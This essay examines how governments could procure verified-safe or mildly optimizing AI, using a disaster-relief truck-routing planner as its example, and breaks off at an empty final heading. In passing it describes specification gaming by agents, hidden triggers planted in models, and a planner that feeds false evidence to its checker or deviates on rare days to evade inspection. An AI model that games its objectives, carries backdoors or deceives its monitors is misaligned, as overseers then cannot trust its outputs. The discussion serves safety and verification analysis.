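# Public procurement as a way to require verified-safe AI at a higher price

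## What would a government be buying if it bought verified-safe AI?

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, services and building works by governments and their agencies. Most of these purchases are routine, but public buyers have occasionally contracted for technology that was safer or more secure than anything on the market, and paid more to get it. It is less clear whether they could do the same with artificial intelligence, by paying for a safety guarantee or for deliberate limits on how hard a system optimizes.

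The government might be buying either of two things that AI researchers have described. The first is *guaranteed-safe AI*, a system that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee (a proof or a bound on the probability of harm) that people other than the seller can check. The second is a system designed for *mild optimization*, which means it looks for a good enough answer instead of the highest-scoring one.

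For example, a disaster-relief agency might want to buy an AI planner that routes its supply trucks after floods and earthquakes. Each morning, the planner would use data on depot stocks, shelter needs and road conditions to produce a plan that assigns each truck a load, a shelter and a route. The agency could accept a plan that wastes diesel, but not one that sends a loaded truck over a bridge too weak to hold it or leaves a shelter without water.

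### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines such a system by three components that surround the AI. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its outputs. For the truck planner, it covers the roads and bridges, their load limits and travel times, and how fast each shelter uses up its supplies. The *safety specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not bring about. The agency's specification is that no truck may cross a bridge whose load limit it exceeds and no shelter's supplies may fall below reserve. The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does.

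The guarantee combines the specification, the world model and the verifier. In its strongest form, it is a proof that the system will meet the specification for every input, as long as the world behaves as the model describes. A weaker form is a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, and a still weaker one is an estimate that converges on such a limit as the verifier gets more computing time.

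For the trucks, the verifier's work is mostly arithmetic. It adds the weight of each truck to the weight of its cargo, compares the sum with the limit of every bridge on the route, and projects each shelter's stock up to the next delivery. Drivers never receive a plan that fails. The verifier checks only the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't depend on how the developer produced the AI, so the buyer's guarantee can hold even if nobody understands the neural network that wrote the plan.

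The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. The specification should encode society's own criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. A public agency is unusually well suited to write it. Whether a shelter's reserve means one day of water or three, for example, is a question of public policy that a software vendor should not decide.

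Passing many tests doesn't establish that a planner is safe, because testers can miss failures and their findings hold only while conditions resemble the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. Similarly, a planner with a clean record in three spring floods has shown little about how it would perform in an earthquake.

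A guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification in the model over n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues note in a footnote that one should then believe the system will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If each step is one truck trip and the road map is wrong for one trip in a thousand, this minimum is about 90 percent over 100 trips and about 37 percent over 1,000. To keep it at 99 percent over 1,000 trips, the agency would need a map that is wrong for no more than about one trip in 100,000. The actual probabilities may be higher, since an error in the map need not cause an accident. A cleverer proof cannot raise the minimum without a better map, and the agency knows least about its map's accuracy in the days after a flood.

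Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would be a sign that accurate models are possible, and that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit. The argument from capable AI does little to help an agency that could not read the model inside such a system. The argument about explicit assumptions is better, because an engineer from the roads department can dispute a number in a table of bridges but not a weight in a neural network.

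There are also ways to make it less dangerous to depend on the model. Where people are hard to predict, the modeller can list a set of possible behaviours and require the specification to hold for all of them, so that the plan must keep every shelter above reserve even if any driver sets off two hours late. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup that takes over if it is. If a driver reported that a bridge shown as open on the map was missing, the agency's system would halt, and human dispatchers would use a few roads they had inspected themselves. The same researchers also suggest approving the system only for a limited period and verifying it again before the next. A guarantee that covers one day's truck trips is easier to produce than an open-ended one, but it makes the whole month safer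 only if somebody corrects the map each night.

A buyer also has to decide how strong a guarantee to ask for. Dalrymple and colleagues rate each component on a scale. World models run from level 0 (none at all) to level 5 (a specification that holds in every possible world), safety specifications from 0 to 7, and verifiers from 0 to 10. A standard set of tests is a level 2 verifier. A sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read. In their view, only verifier levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. A tender that asked only for "verified" AI would therefore specify very little, because a vendor with a test suite and a vendor with a proof could both use the word. The levels engineers can reach today depend heavily on the task.

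### Mild optimization

A plan can meet the agency's specification and still be foolish in a way nobody thought to forbid. If the developer scores plans by tonnes delivered before nightfall, the best-scoring plan may be to shuttle bottled water to the nearest shelter all day while a clinic two hours away waits for a few kilos of insulin. That plan meets the specification because every bridge holds and every shelter stays above its reserve.

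*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by steering in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. AI researchers call this specification-gaming. The underlying problem is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people or programs aim at it.

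Mild optimization is an attempt to build AI that completes a task without going to extremes. The entry *Mild optimization* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, illustrates it with an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a maximizer keeps looking for ways to raise the probability that at least one car is pink, say from 0.999 to 0.9999. Setting a pass mark does not solve this by itself. If any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success is acceptable, then so is an extreme plan with a 99.999999 percent chance, and so is handing the job to a maximizer.

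Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a more exact rule called the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a list of ordinary options weighted by, for instance, how likely a person would be to choose each one. It ranks these options by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to their original weights. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth. With q = 1, it only imitates ordinary behaviour, and as q shrinks towards zero, it turns into a maximizer.

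The rule is appealing because it bounds harm, and the proof takes two lines. D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, and h(a) is the harm the action does, which is unknown but never negative.

For every action a, Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q, because the quantilizer gives zero probability to the actions it drops and multiplies the probability of those it keeps by at most 1/q.

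Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·h(a), so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour.

In the relief agency, the base distribution could be the plans that its experienced dispatchers would write. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, all equally likely, and one would end in disaster for a reason missing from both the score and the specification. A dispatcher would choose it once in 1,000 days on average. If the flaw in the score also ranks that plan first, a maximizer will choose it every day. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it chooses the disastrous one once in 100 days on average, ten times as often as a dispatcher and the most the bound allows. Random choice helps because the options a maximizer picks tend to be ones with errors in their scores. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues,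 2017) proves a related result for agents that learn from a faulty reward signal. If no more than 0.1 percent of situations carry a false reward, an agent that picks at random among high-reward situations loses at most about 6 percent of the achievable reward in the long run, while an agent that seeks the highest reward can lose nearly all of it. The proof assumes that truly good situations are plentiful and that the agent can reach and stay in any of them.

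The quantilizer's bound is useful only if the base distribution's average harm is small, because the bound is ten times that average. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, another Alignment Forum text, formally assumes that the cost is unknown and never negative, and that its average under the reference distribution stays below a fixed limit. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes she often makes herself. If the dispatchers regularly forget the clinic, the quantilizer may forget it up to ten times as often.

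The guarantee requires that harm never be negative. Carey shows that it disappears if the missing considerations can be benefits of any size as well as harms. A wonderful plan can then offset a dreadful one in the average, and the quantilizer may pick the dreadful one more often. MIRI also reported that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One possible reason is that the increase in risk the bound allows multiplies with each decision. If the system quantilizes afresh at each of three successive decisions with q = 0.1, a harm that needs three particular choices in a row can become up to 1,000 times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. A planner that draws the whole day's plan at once avoids this within the day.

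How to set q is another open question. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) calculate it from the risk the operator will accept. If dispatchers' plans end badly once in 1,000 days and the agency can tolerate once in 50, then q is 0.001 divided by 0.02, or 0.05. But they also ask where a trusted distribution comes from and how anyone would estimate its average error. They call the method risky because lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly all at once. Operators might be tempted to keep lowering q in the second week of a flood.

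Experiments with quantilizers have been small. Carey built three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores, including one in which a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward rather than for moving. A standard learning program that maximized the score gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure each time. Compared with a program that imitated human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game. An agency might fairly ask whether it needs a mildly optimizing planner or just a faster way to do what its dispatchers already do.

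### A claim about outcomes and a choice of design

A guarantee about outcomes is easier for a government to check than a quantilizer's design. An inspector with the road map, the specification and a given morning's plan can rerun the check on the guarantee without the seller's help and get a yes or a no. A quantilizer is a form of mild optimization, a design that deliberately lowers performance. A plan it drew at random from the top tenth looks like any other decent plan. To confirm that the planner works this way, the inspector has to see how the seller built it, what base distribution it uses and what value of the fraction q is in force. Even then, the bound only limits harm to ten times whatever the dispatchers would have caused, and it doesn't specify that amount.

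They also protect against different failures. The specification covers the harms somebody wrote down, while the quantilizer gives some protection against others, provided that ordinary behaviour seldom causes them. An agency could ask for both by having the planner draw at random from the best tenth of the ordinary plans that pass the verifier. This loosens the quantilizer's bound slightly, because removing plans makes each remaining one more likely to be drawn. If 80 percent of the dispatchers' plans pass, the factor rises from 10 to at most 12.5.

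Either way, the agency accepts a *price premium*, which here means everything a buyer gives up for the guarantee or the restraint: a higher purchase price, recurring checks and lower performance. With a guarantee, much of the premium, whatever its size, may be visible on an invoice. With mild optimization, some of it is a reduction in the tonnes delivered.

### How a public purchase runs

Officials are spending public money and have to be able to explain why they chose one planner over another, so a public purchase usually has five steps. The agency first establishes its *need*, meaning what it lacks and what it can spend. It then issues a *tender*, a public invitation to bid that sets out the contract requirements and the criteria for judging bids. In the *evaluation*, officials compare the bids against those criteria. In the *award*, the agency chooses a winner and signs the contract, though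 losing bidders can often challenge the decision. During *performance*, the seller delivers, and the agency inspects, accepts and pays.

The two products are difficult to buy for different reasons. For a guaranteed-safe planner, much of the difficulty is in the tender. The agency has to write both a contract requirement (the seller shall deliver a verifier that checks every plan) and the safety specification that the verifier will check against, and these call for different skills. It also has to say which grade of guarantee it wants and who supplies the road map. For a mildly optimizing planner, the risk is in the evaluation. If officials rank the bidders by tonnes delivered in a demonstration, they penalize the property the agency asked for, and an ordinary maximizer may well win.

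Both kinds of guarantee are hard to maintain over the life of a contract. In a relief operation, the world model goes out of date daily as crews repair some bridges and floods destroy others, so a guarantee that was sound at delivery becomes less reliable unless the contract requires someone to update the model. A quantilizer's base distribution needs the same upkeep, and the contract also needs to specify who may change q, the fraction of top-ranked actions from which the quantilizer samples.

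## Which safety guarantees could a contract demand today?

If a contract demands a guarantee that no seller can meet, the government will get no bids, or bids from sellers who interpret "guarantee" loosely. Before it asks for guaranteed-safe AI, it has to find out which guarantees engineers can deliver. At the end of 2026, they can prove a good deal about ordinary software, something about small neural networks, and almost nothing about how the largest AI models will behave in general. The most useful arrangement for a buyer is probably to have proven ordinary software check the output of a model about which nobody has proved anything.

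### Ordinary software

The strongest evidence a bidder can offer is a formal proof that a program meets its specification. An engineer writes the specification in a logical language and proves that the program satisfies it for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof, so the buyer doesn't have to follow it or trust whoever found it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof, like a needle in a haystack, is hard to find but easy to recognise, and that humans can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code.

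It therefore matters little whether a person or an AI wrote the program, as long as a proof comes with it. A person still has to read the specification carefully, because a login program that admits nobody satisfies the rule "admit no one without the right password". *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) sets out the current plan of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

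Verified software has a respectable record. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. She also concedes that the effort of proving software correct has scaled poorly with program size, though she expects AI tools to change this. Many governments would pay to have old code translated into a safer programming language with a proof that it still behaves the same way. As of 2024, however, Dalrymple and colleagues knew of solutions only for simple cases, such as programs that compute a result and alter nothing else.

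Software proofs also don't cover the hardware. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips they run on. A contract should therefore require a threat model (a list of what an attacker can and cannot do) along with the proof. ARIA's current call for proposals is a fair template. It requires machine-checked proofs of key security properties under stated threat models, and a separate team then attacks the result.

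### Small neural networks

A neural network is also a program, but nobody wrote its logic, which is arithmetic on learned numbers. Many networks are built from units that either pass their input on or output zero. For any one combination of passing and zero units, the network reduces to simple linear arithmetic. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations, so verification tools rule out enormous groups of them at once.

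The classic example is a 2017 study by Guy Katz and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, of 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. Each network had 300 units and turned five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, into scores for five possible manoeuvres. They proved for dozens of the networks that when another aircraft was close, straight ahead and approaching, the network would never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice. The proof covers only the network's advice for those five numbers, not a faulty sensor or a pilot who ignores the advice.

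Since 2020, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has tested tools that try to prove or refute properties of a shared set of networks within a time limit. These have ranged from the collision-avoidance networks to image classifiers with millions of parameters (learned numbers). The usual property for image classifiers is local robustness, meaning that sufficiently small changes to a given picture never change its label. Suppose the relief agency buys a network that spots damaged bridges in drone photographs. A bidder might prove that slight changes in brightness never alter the labels the network gives to 500 sample photographs, but this would not show that any of those labels is correct.

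Ammann says it may not be practical to find a direct, closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and she sees more promise in certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the system a number, like the height of a marble in a bowl. The number is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If the controller lowers the number at every step, and the decreases don't shrink to nothing before it reaches zero, the system settles into the desired state. An AI can search for a suitable function, and a much simpler program can then confirm that it meets these conditions. Ammann presents this as research that her programme supports, so a tender that demanded such a certificate for a whole power grid would require bidders to do research.

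### A proven checker around an unproven model

In the truck-routing example, the agency wants guarantees about the plans of a large model that no tool can analyse. It can get them by proving something about a much smaller program. Jackson (2021) describes a version of this for robots and vehicles, called "certified control". The main controller proposes an action and attaches explicit evidence that the action is safe. A monitor checks the evidence and, if it is insufficient, blocks the action or substitutes a safer one. The monitor can be simple because it doesn't have to interpret the surroundings itself.

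For the trucks, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. The planner proposes a plan, with the bridges on each route and the expected stock at each shelter.
2. The checker compares the plan with the specification, using the agency's road map.
3. Drivers receive only plans that the checker has accepted. After a rejection, the planner tries again or a backup takes over.
4. Engineers prove one statement about the checker: if it accepts a plan, the plan meets the specification on that map.
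5. It follows that every plan the drivers receive meets the specification on that map.

Step 5 would hold even if the planner were a saboteur.

Researchers have tried the idea on language models. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote two programs for a robot to turn right at an intersection. The safety check rejected one because it kept the robot moving even when it had detected a pedestrian. The other passed and led to a safe turn. *SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar filter to automated driving. It translates a language model's suggestion into a logical formula and calculates the set of positions the car could reach while obeying it. If that set is empty at any moment in the planning period, the suggestion fails. The strength of the guarantee depends on how well the system predicts the other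 traffic.

The guarantee still leaves much uncovered, including whether the evidence is accurate. A planner that can supply its own figure for a bridge's load limit can supply a false one, so the checker should read the limits from records that the planner cannot edit. The planner must also be unable to act except by submitting plans, because a model that can telephone a depot or change the road map can do harm without submitting one.

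A subtler weakness comes from the planner's search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models of the environment, that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. Suppose one bridge in a thousand has a load limit recorded too high. A planner looking for short routes for heavy trucks will tend to choose those bridges, because they appear to carry loads that neighbouring bridges cannot. The error rate among the bridges it uses could then be far above one in a thousand, and an agency that estimated its map's accuracy from a random sample of bridges would overstate its guarantee.

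The backup matters too, because a self-driving car cannot simply switch off at speed, and a relief operation that halts every truck after a rejection will eventually leave a shelter without water. A checker that rejects everything would meet the safety standard in step 4, so the contract must also set a minimum rate of acceptable plans. No checker catches a harm that the specification omits, such as harm to the clinic waiting for insulin.

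### Bounds from testing

Where nobody can write a proof, a bidder can still offer a statistical claim that the system fails less often than a stated rate. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, one may conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have about a 37 percent chance of passing that test. At 95 percent confidence, a common standard, passing supports only the claim that the car fails less than about three times per million miles.

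As a general rule, n trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 1,000 truck trips without a failure, the agency can claim fewer than three failures per 1,000 trips. To claim fewer than one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 such trips, which would take more than eight years at 100 trips a day.

Redundant checks can reduce the testing needed to show a low failure rate. If two checks each miss one overloaded truck in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss one overloaded truck in a million. But two checks that use the same map will share its errors, so a bidder who multiplies the two rates should have to show why the failures are independent.

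Test results also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers might become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them, which would make an accurate test result obsolete. Some newer methods adjust their claims as the data ages. *CERT-FLOW*, a preprint by Attri about a scout robot crossing changing terrain, calculates a range that contains the cost of the best route with high probability, and corrects that range as the information about the terrain gets older. The robot can also inspect, at extra cost, the stretches of road that would narrow the range fastest. The range concerns the cost of a route, so it isn't a safety guarantee, but an agency could sensibly ask for a flood map whose stated confidence falls with every day since the last inspection.

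### People in the model

A serious objection to the whole approach is that nobody can validate a model of people or of a society. An engineer can measure a bridge's load limit, but no comparable measurement exists for what a crowd will do when a convoy arrives with half the expected food.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and open to inspection, since such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. They again propose listing possible behaviours and requiring the guarantee to cover all of them. They would also allow one system to combine rigorous models of sensors and machinery with weaker models of social life.

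The reply works for drivers who set off late, because the list is short and a plan can allow for everything on it. It works less well for crowds. A short list may omit what people actually do, and no plan can pass if the list includes everything, such as a riot at each depot and every driver staying at home. Learning the model from data doesn't remove this difficulty. Wang and colleagues observe that a physics simulator can come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, while a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises, and that accurate prediction doesn't by itself establish safe behaviour.

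Even an environment without people can be too large to verify. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that methods for building provably correct controllers need an explicit, finite model of the environment and become impractical in open-ended settings. He describes a delivery robot, trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor, that finds a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts a safe trip because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. He proposes that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified. A contract can require a simple version of this today by limiting the guarantee to roads that someone has inspected within a stated period.

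### General claims about frontier models

Many buyers would most like a guarantee that a general-purpose model won't cause harm whatever people ask of it, but this claim has the weakest evidence. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities for AI safety, drawing on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It concludes that current models and methods don't allow strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose ones. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who wrote in a personal capacity and whose employers would have benefited from a more favourable finding.

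Part of the difficulty is specifying what to prove. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone has to define harm and model what readers do with the advice. A weaker rule, that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Testing is also limited, because a developer or intruder can plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect.

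Song and colleagues suggest applying proofs to the code a model writes, the software that connects it to other tools, and the measures that contain it, rather than to the model itself. A contract for a frontier model could require a proof that the model's server accepts connections only from the agency's network, and the results of standard tests of the model's behaviour. The test results let officials compare bidders, but they do not guarantee how the model will respond to the next request.

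### How ARIA changed its plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the closest thing to a government attempt to produce guaranteed-safe AI, so its history helps show what a buyer can expect. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One part of the programme would build the tools, another would develop the machine learning, and a third would apply both to problems such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a total budget of £59 million.

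In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director and the lead author of the guaranteed-safe AI framework, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. AI companies' models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon supply many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. ARIA then also dropped the next round of applications to physical systems. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI before such systems became openly available, but concluded that it had failed to do so.

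Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, published the revised plan in May 2026. It moves the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, starts with cybersecurity, and runs until the end of 2027. It also drops the goal of an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and is now working with industrial partners. The first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026, and in early December ARIA still planned, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, to announce the winners in the coming months. A rolling call has since opened, with eight-week cycles of work. None of these pages describes a finished, verified AI planner that an agency could buy. Ammann lists transport routing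 and supply chains among possible later applications, so ARIA still wants what the relief agency is asking for, but is putting firewalls and other security software first.

### Writing mild optimization into a contract

Mild optimization is difficult to specify for a different reason. An inspector can't test a requirement like "The system shall not optimize too hard." A partial remedy is to set a goal that can be fully met. Dalrymple and colleagues insist that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the pressure to optimize can end. A contract could therefore ask for "three days of water at every shelter" rather than "as much water as possible." But a system could still reach a finite goal in extreme ways, so the contract also has to limit the system's search for solutions.

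For a quantilizer, the seller could disclose the base distribution, the scoring rule and the value of q. The inspector could then rank each day's plan by score against a large sample from the base distribution. With q = 0.1, the chosen plans should spread evenly over the top tenth, whereas a maximizer's would cluster at the very top. A month of plans would usually be enough to tell a quantilizer from a maximizer.

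Without the disclosure, the plans prove little. Even with it, a system could behave as a quantilizer on 999 days in 1,000 and do something else on the remaining one. An inspector who watched for 100 days would have less than a 10 percent chance of being present for the exception. The quantilizer's safety bound concerns rare, harmful choices, which a short inspection is likely to miss.

A better requirement would limit what the system can choose from. Suppose the agency itself runs a program that draws ten plans each morning from the base distribution, and the seller's AI may only pick one of the ten. If D(a) is the probability that a single draw produces plan a, then

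P(the AI picks a) ≤ P(a is among the ten) ≤ 10 · D(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, however the AI makes its choice. The inspector only has to confirm that the program that draws the plans works and that each released plan was one of the ten drawn that morning. Performance is somewhat lower than the quantilizer's, since the best of ten ordinary plans ranks on average at about the 91st percentile, against the 95th for the quantilizer. The agency also needs a program that imitates its dispatchers faithfully, including how rarely they do something disastrous, and nobody can confirm that from a few months of records.

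### Claims a bidder could support

The table lists what a tender could ask for at the end of 2026, starting with the guarantees that have the strongest evidence. The limit on optimization comes near the end because, although its mathematics is sound, there is little evidence of how well it works in practice.

| Claim | Evidence a bidder could hand over | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| This program meets its specification for every input | Source code, specification, threat model and a proof that the agency can recheck | Security-critical components of modest size, such as operating-system cores and firewalls |
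| This network never gives a listed bad output for inputs in a stated range | The network, the exact property and the output of a verification tool | Small controllers with few inputs; image classifiers, for slight changes to given pictures |
| No plan takes effect unless it meets the specification in the world model | Proof of the checker, the world model with its sources, a tested backup and the rate of rejected plans | Routing, scheduling and simple robot tasks with measurable rules |
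| The system fails less often than a stated rate, with stated confidence | Complete test records, the sampling method and the conditions covered | Frequent, repetitive tasks in stable conditions |
| The system chooses only among a fixed number of ordinary options | The drawing program, the base distribution and daily logs | Tasks with a long record of acceptable human decisions |
| A general-purpose model will not cause harm | Test results only, which do not amount to a guarantee | None at present |

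## How much more would verified or mildly optimizing AI cost?

A safer planner would cost the relief agency money once for a proof, again whenever engineers change something the proof depends on, and every day because its plans cost more than an unrestricted planner's. The agency can't look up a price because no finished product exists. The best available figures come from verified ordinary software, experiments with AI-written proofs and, for mild optimization, theory and arithmetic.

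### The cost of one proof

The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code. Klein et al. (2014), who built and verified it, put the design and coding at 2.2 person-years and the proof that the code meets its specification at about 20. Of those 20 person-years, 9 went into tools, libraries and other groundwork, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The total was $362 per line of code. They expected a team repeating the work on a new kernel to need 8 person-years, or $127 per line.

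The verified seL4 kernel cost about $3.1 million, or $362 per line, which is less than conventional high-assurance software costs. An industry rule of thumb is $1,000 per line for certification at level 6 of 7 under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, calculates that the conventional process would have cost about $8.7 million and given less assurance.

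Klein et al. give rough, conservative estimates of the effort spent building the kernel and proving it correct, though they counted effort week by week for some later tasks. The $1,000 is a rule of thumb, which they once misprinted as $10,000. They also limit their conclusions to systems of about seL4's size.

Their most quoted conclusion, that verified software costs only about twice as much as ordinary software, is based on comparing the 8 person-years of a hypothetical second attempt with 4 person-years, a standard formula's estimate for a conventional kernel of that length. The team actually wrote the kernel in 2.2 person-years. By that measure, a second attempt would cost nearly four times as much as the unverified code, and the first attempt cost ten times as much. A buyer whose alternative is ordinary commercial software should expect a ratio closer to these larger ones.

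The spending had benefits beyond certification. Student projects and early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the proof of that code began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144. It also made further guarantees easier to prove. Proving that no program can change data without permission took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what Klein et al. estimate it would have taken without the earlier proof.

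The agency needs a proof only for its checker. If the checker has 2,000 lines, seL4's two rates give a price between about $250,000 and $720,000, in dollars of that time and including writing the code. The rates may not transfer well, since a kernel is unusually intricate and a small project spreads its fixed costs over fewer lines. But the price doesn't depend on the size of the AI model, because nobody verifies the model.

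### Proofs written by AI

Most of the cost of a proof is expert labour, and AI systems now do some of it. Rango, a 2025 system, proved 32 percent of 10,396 theorems, mostly from open-source projects. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reported a 100 percent success rate on harder material.

Kan and colleagues' system, Aria (unrelated to the British agency ARIA), gives a general coding assistant one lemma (an intermediate theorem) at a time. The assistant, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7, writes a proof, and a proof checker either accepts it or returns the error for another attempt, up to 30 times. Kan and colleagues deleted the experts' proofs from the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas again in about 380 hours of model time, an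 average of about five minutes each. It then re-proved 217 lemmas in an existing safety proof for parts of the standard library of Rust, a programming language.

The Rust result concerns software that programmers use, which makes it more relevant to a buyer than a mathematics benchmark. But the experts had already written the definitions and the statement of every lemma, so Aria didn't have to decide what to prove. Deciding that can be much of the work. In the larger of seL4's two proof stages, 80 percent of the effort went into establishing invariants, facts that stay true whatever the kernel does, which people had to identify as well as prove. Kan and colleagues also paid a flat subscription, so their experiment gives no cost per proof.

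*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes an experiment that came closer to a complete job. Researchers had Claude Code prove the correctness of one stage of a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. They supplied a template, gave high-level guidance and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the formal proof themselves. Experts had needed several months to write a comparable proof of about 4,200 lines.

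The dollar figures come from work further from deployed software. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), AI agents turned a proof from a research paper into 1,938 machine-checked lines for $139 of model use. The human effort was harder to measure and went mainly into checking that the formal statements meant the same as those in the paper. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) introduced CoCo-Prover, which cut costs on benchmark problems by up to 30.9 percent compared with the strongest competing system.

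*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) gives a less encouraging estimate for seL4 itself, $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees alone. It multiplies the kernel's roughly 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals by $12.60, an earlier AI prover's average cost per benchmark problem. Klein et al.'s figures imply about $139,000 per person-year, so the 11 person-years of human work on the kernel-specific proof cost about $1.5 million. At those prices, AI would save time but little or no money. Nobody has tried proving seL4 this way, and the benchmark average may be a poor guide to the cost of a kernel's many routine goals.

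AI has probably made proofs cheaper to write, but nobody has measured by how much on a complete commercial product. It has done less to reduce the cost of deciding what to prove and checking that the formal statement matches the intention. seL4's lower rate therefore looks like a reasonable starting point for negotiating the price of the agency's checker. A bidder who quoted the higher rate should have to explain why a program that compares truck weights with bridge limits is unusually difficult to verify.

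### Proving it again after a change

Software changes after delivery, and each change can invalidate part of the proof. Klein et al. say they cannot give a general figure for the cost of repairing the proof, but they describe four changes to seL4.

| Change to seL4 | Time to make it | Time to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About a day | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones | One day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
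| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| New kind of access right for faster replies | Not stated | About 1 person-year |

The size of a code change doesn't reliably predict how much effort it takes to verify. The new access right affected less than 5 percent of the code, but verifying it took 17 percent as much effort as the original proof because it broke facts that the rest of the proof relied on. However, a verified kernel doesn't need fixes for implementation errors, a common kind of maintenance.

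The agency can keep most changes out of the costly rows. The proof about its checker holds for any planner and any map, so the seller can replace the AI model every month, or update the map when a bridge is repaired, without a new proof. People still have to inspect the bridges, and over a long flood season their wages could exceed the cost of the proof. Only a change to the rules, such as a new limit on drivers' hours, requires engineers to revisit the proof.

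Costs differ when there is no separate checker and the guarantee applies directly to a small neural network. Every retraining changes the network's weights, so the seller has to run the verification tool again.

### What the buyer gives up in performance

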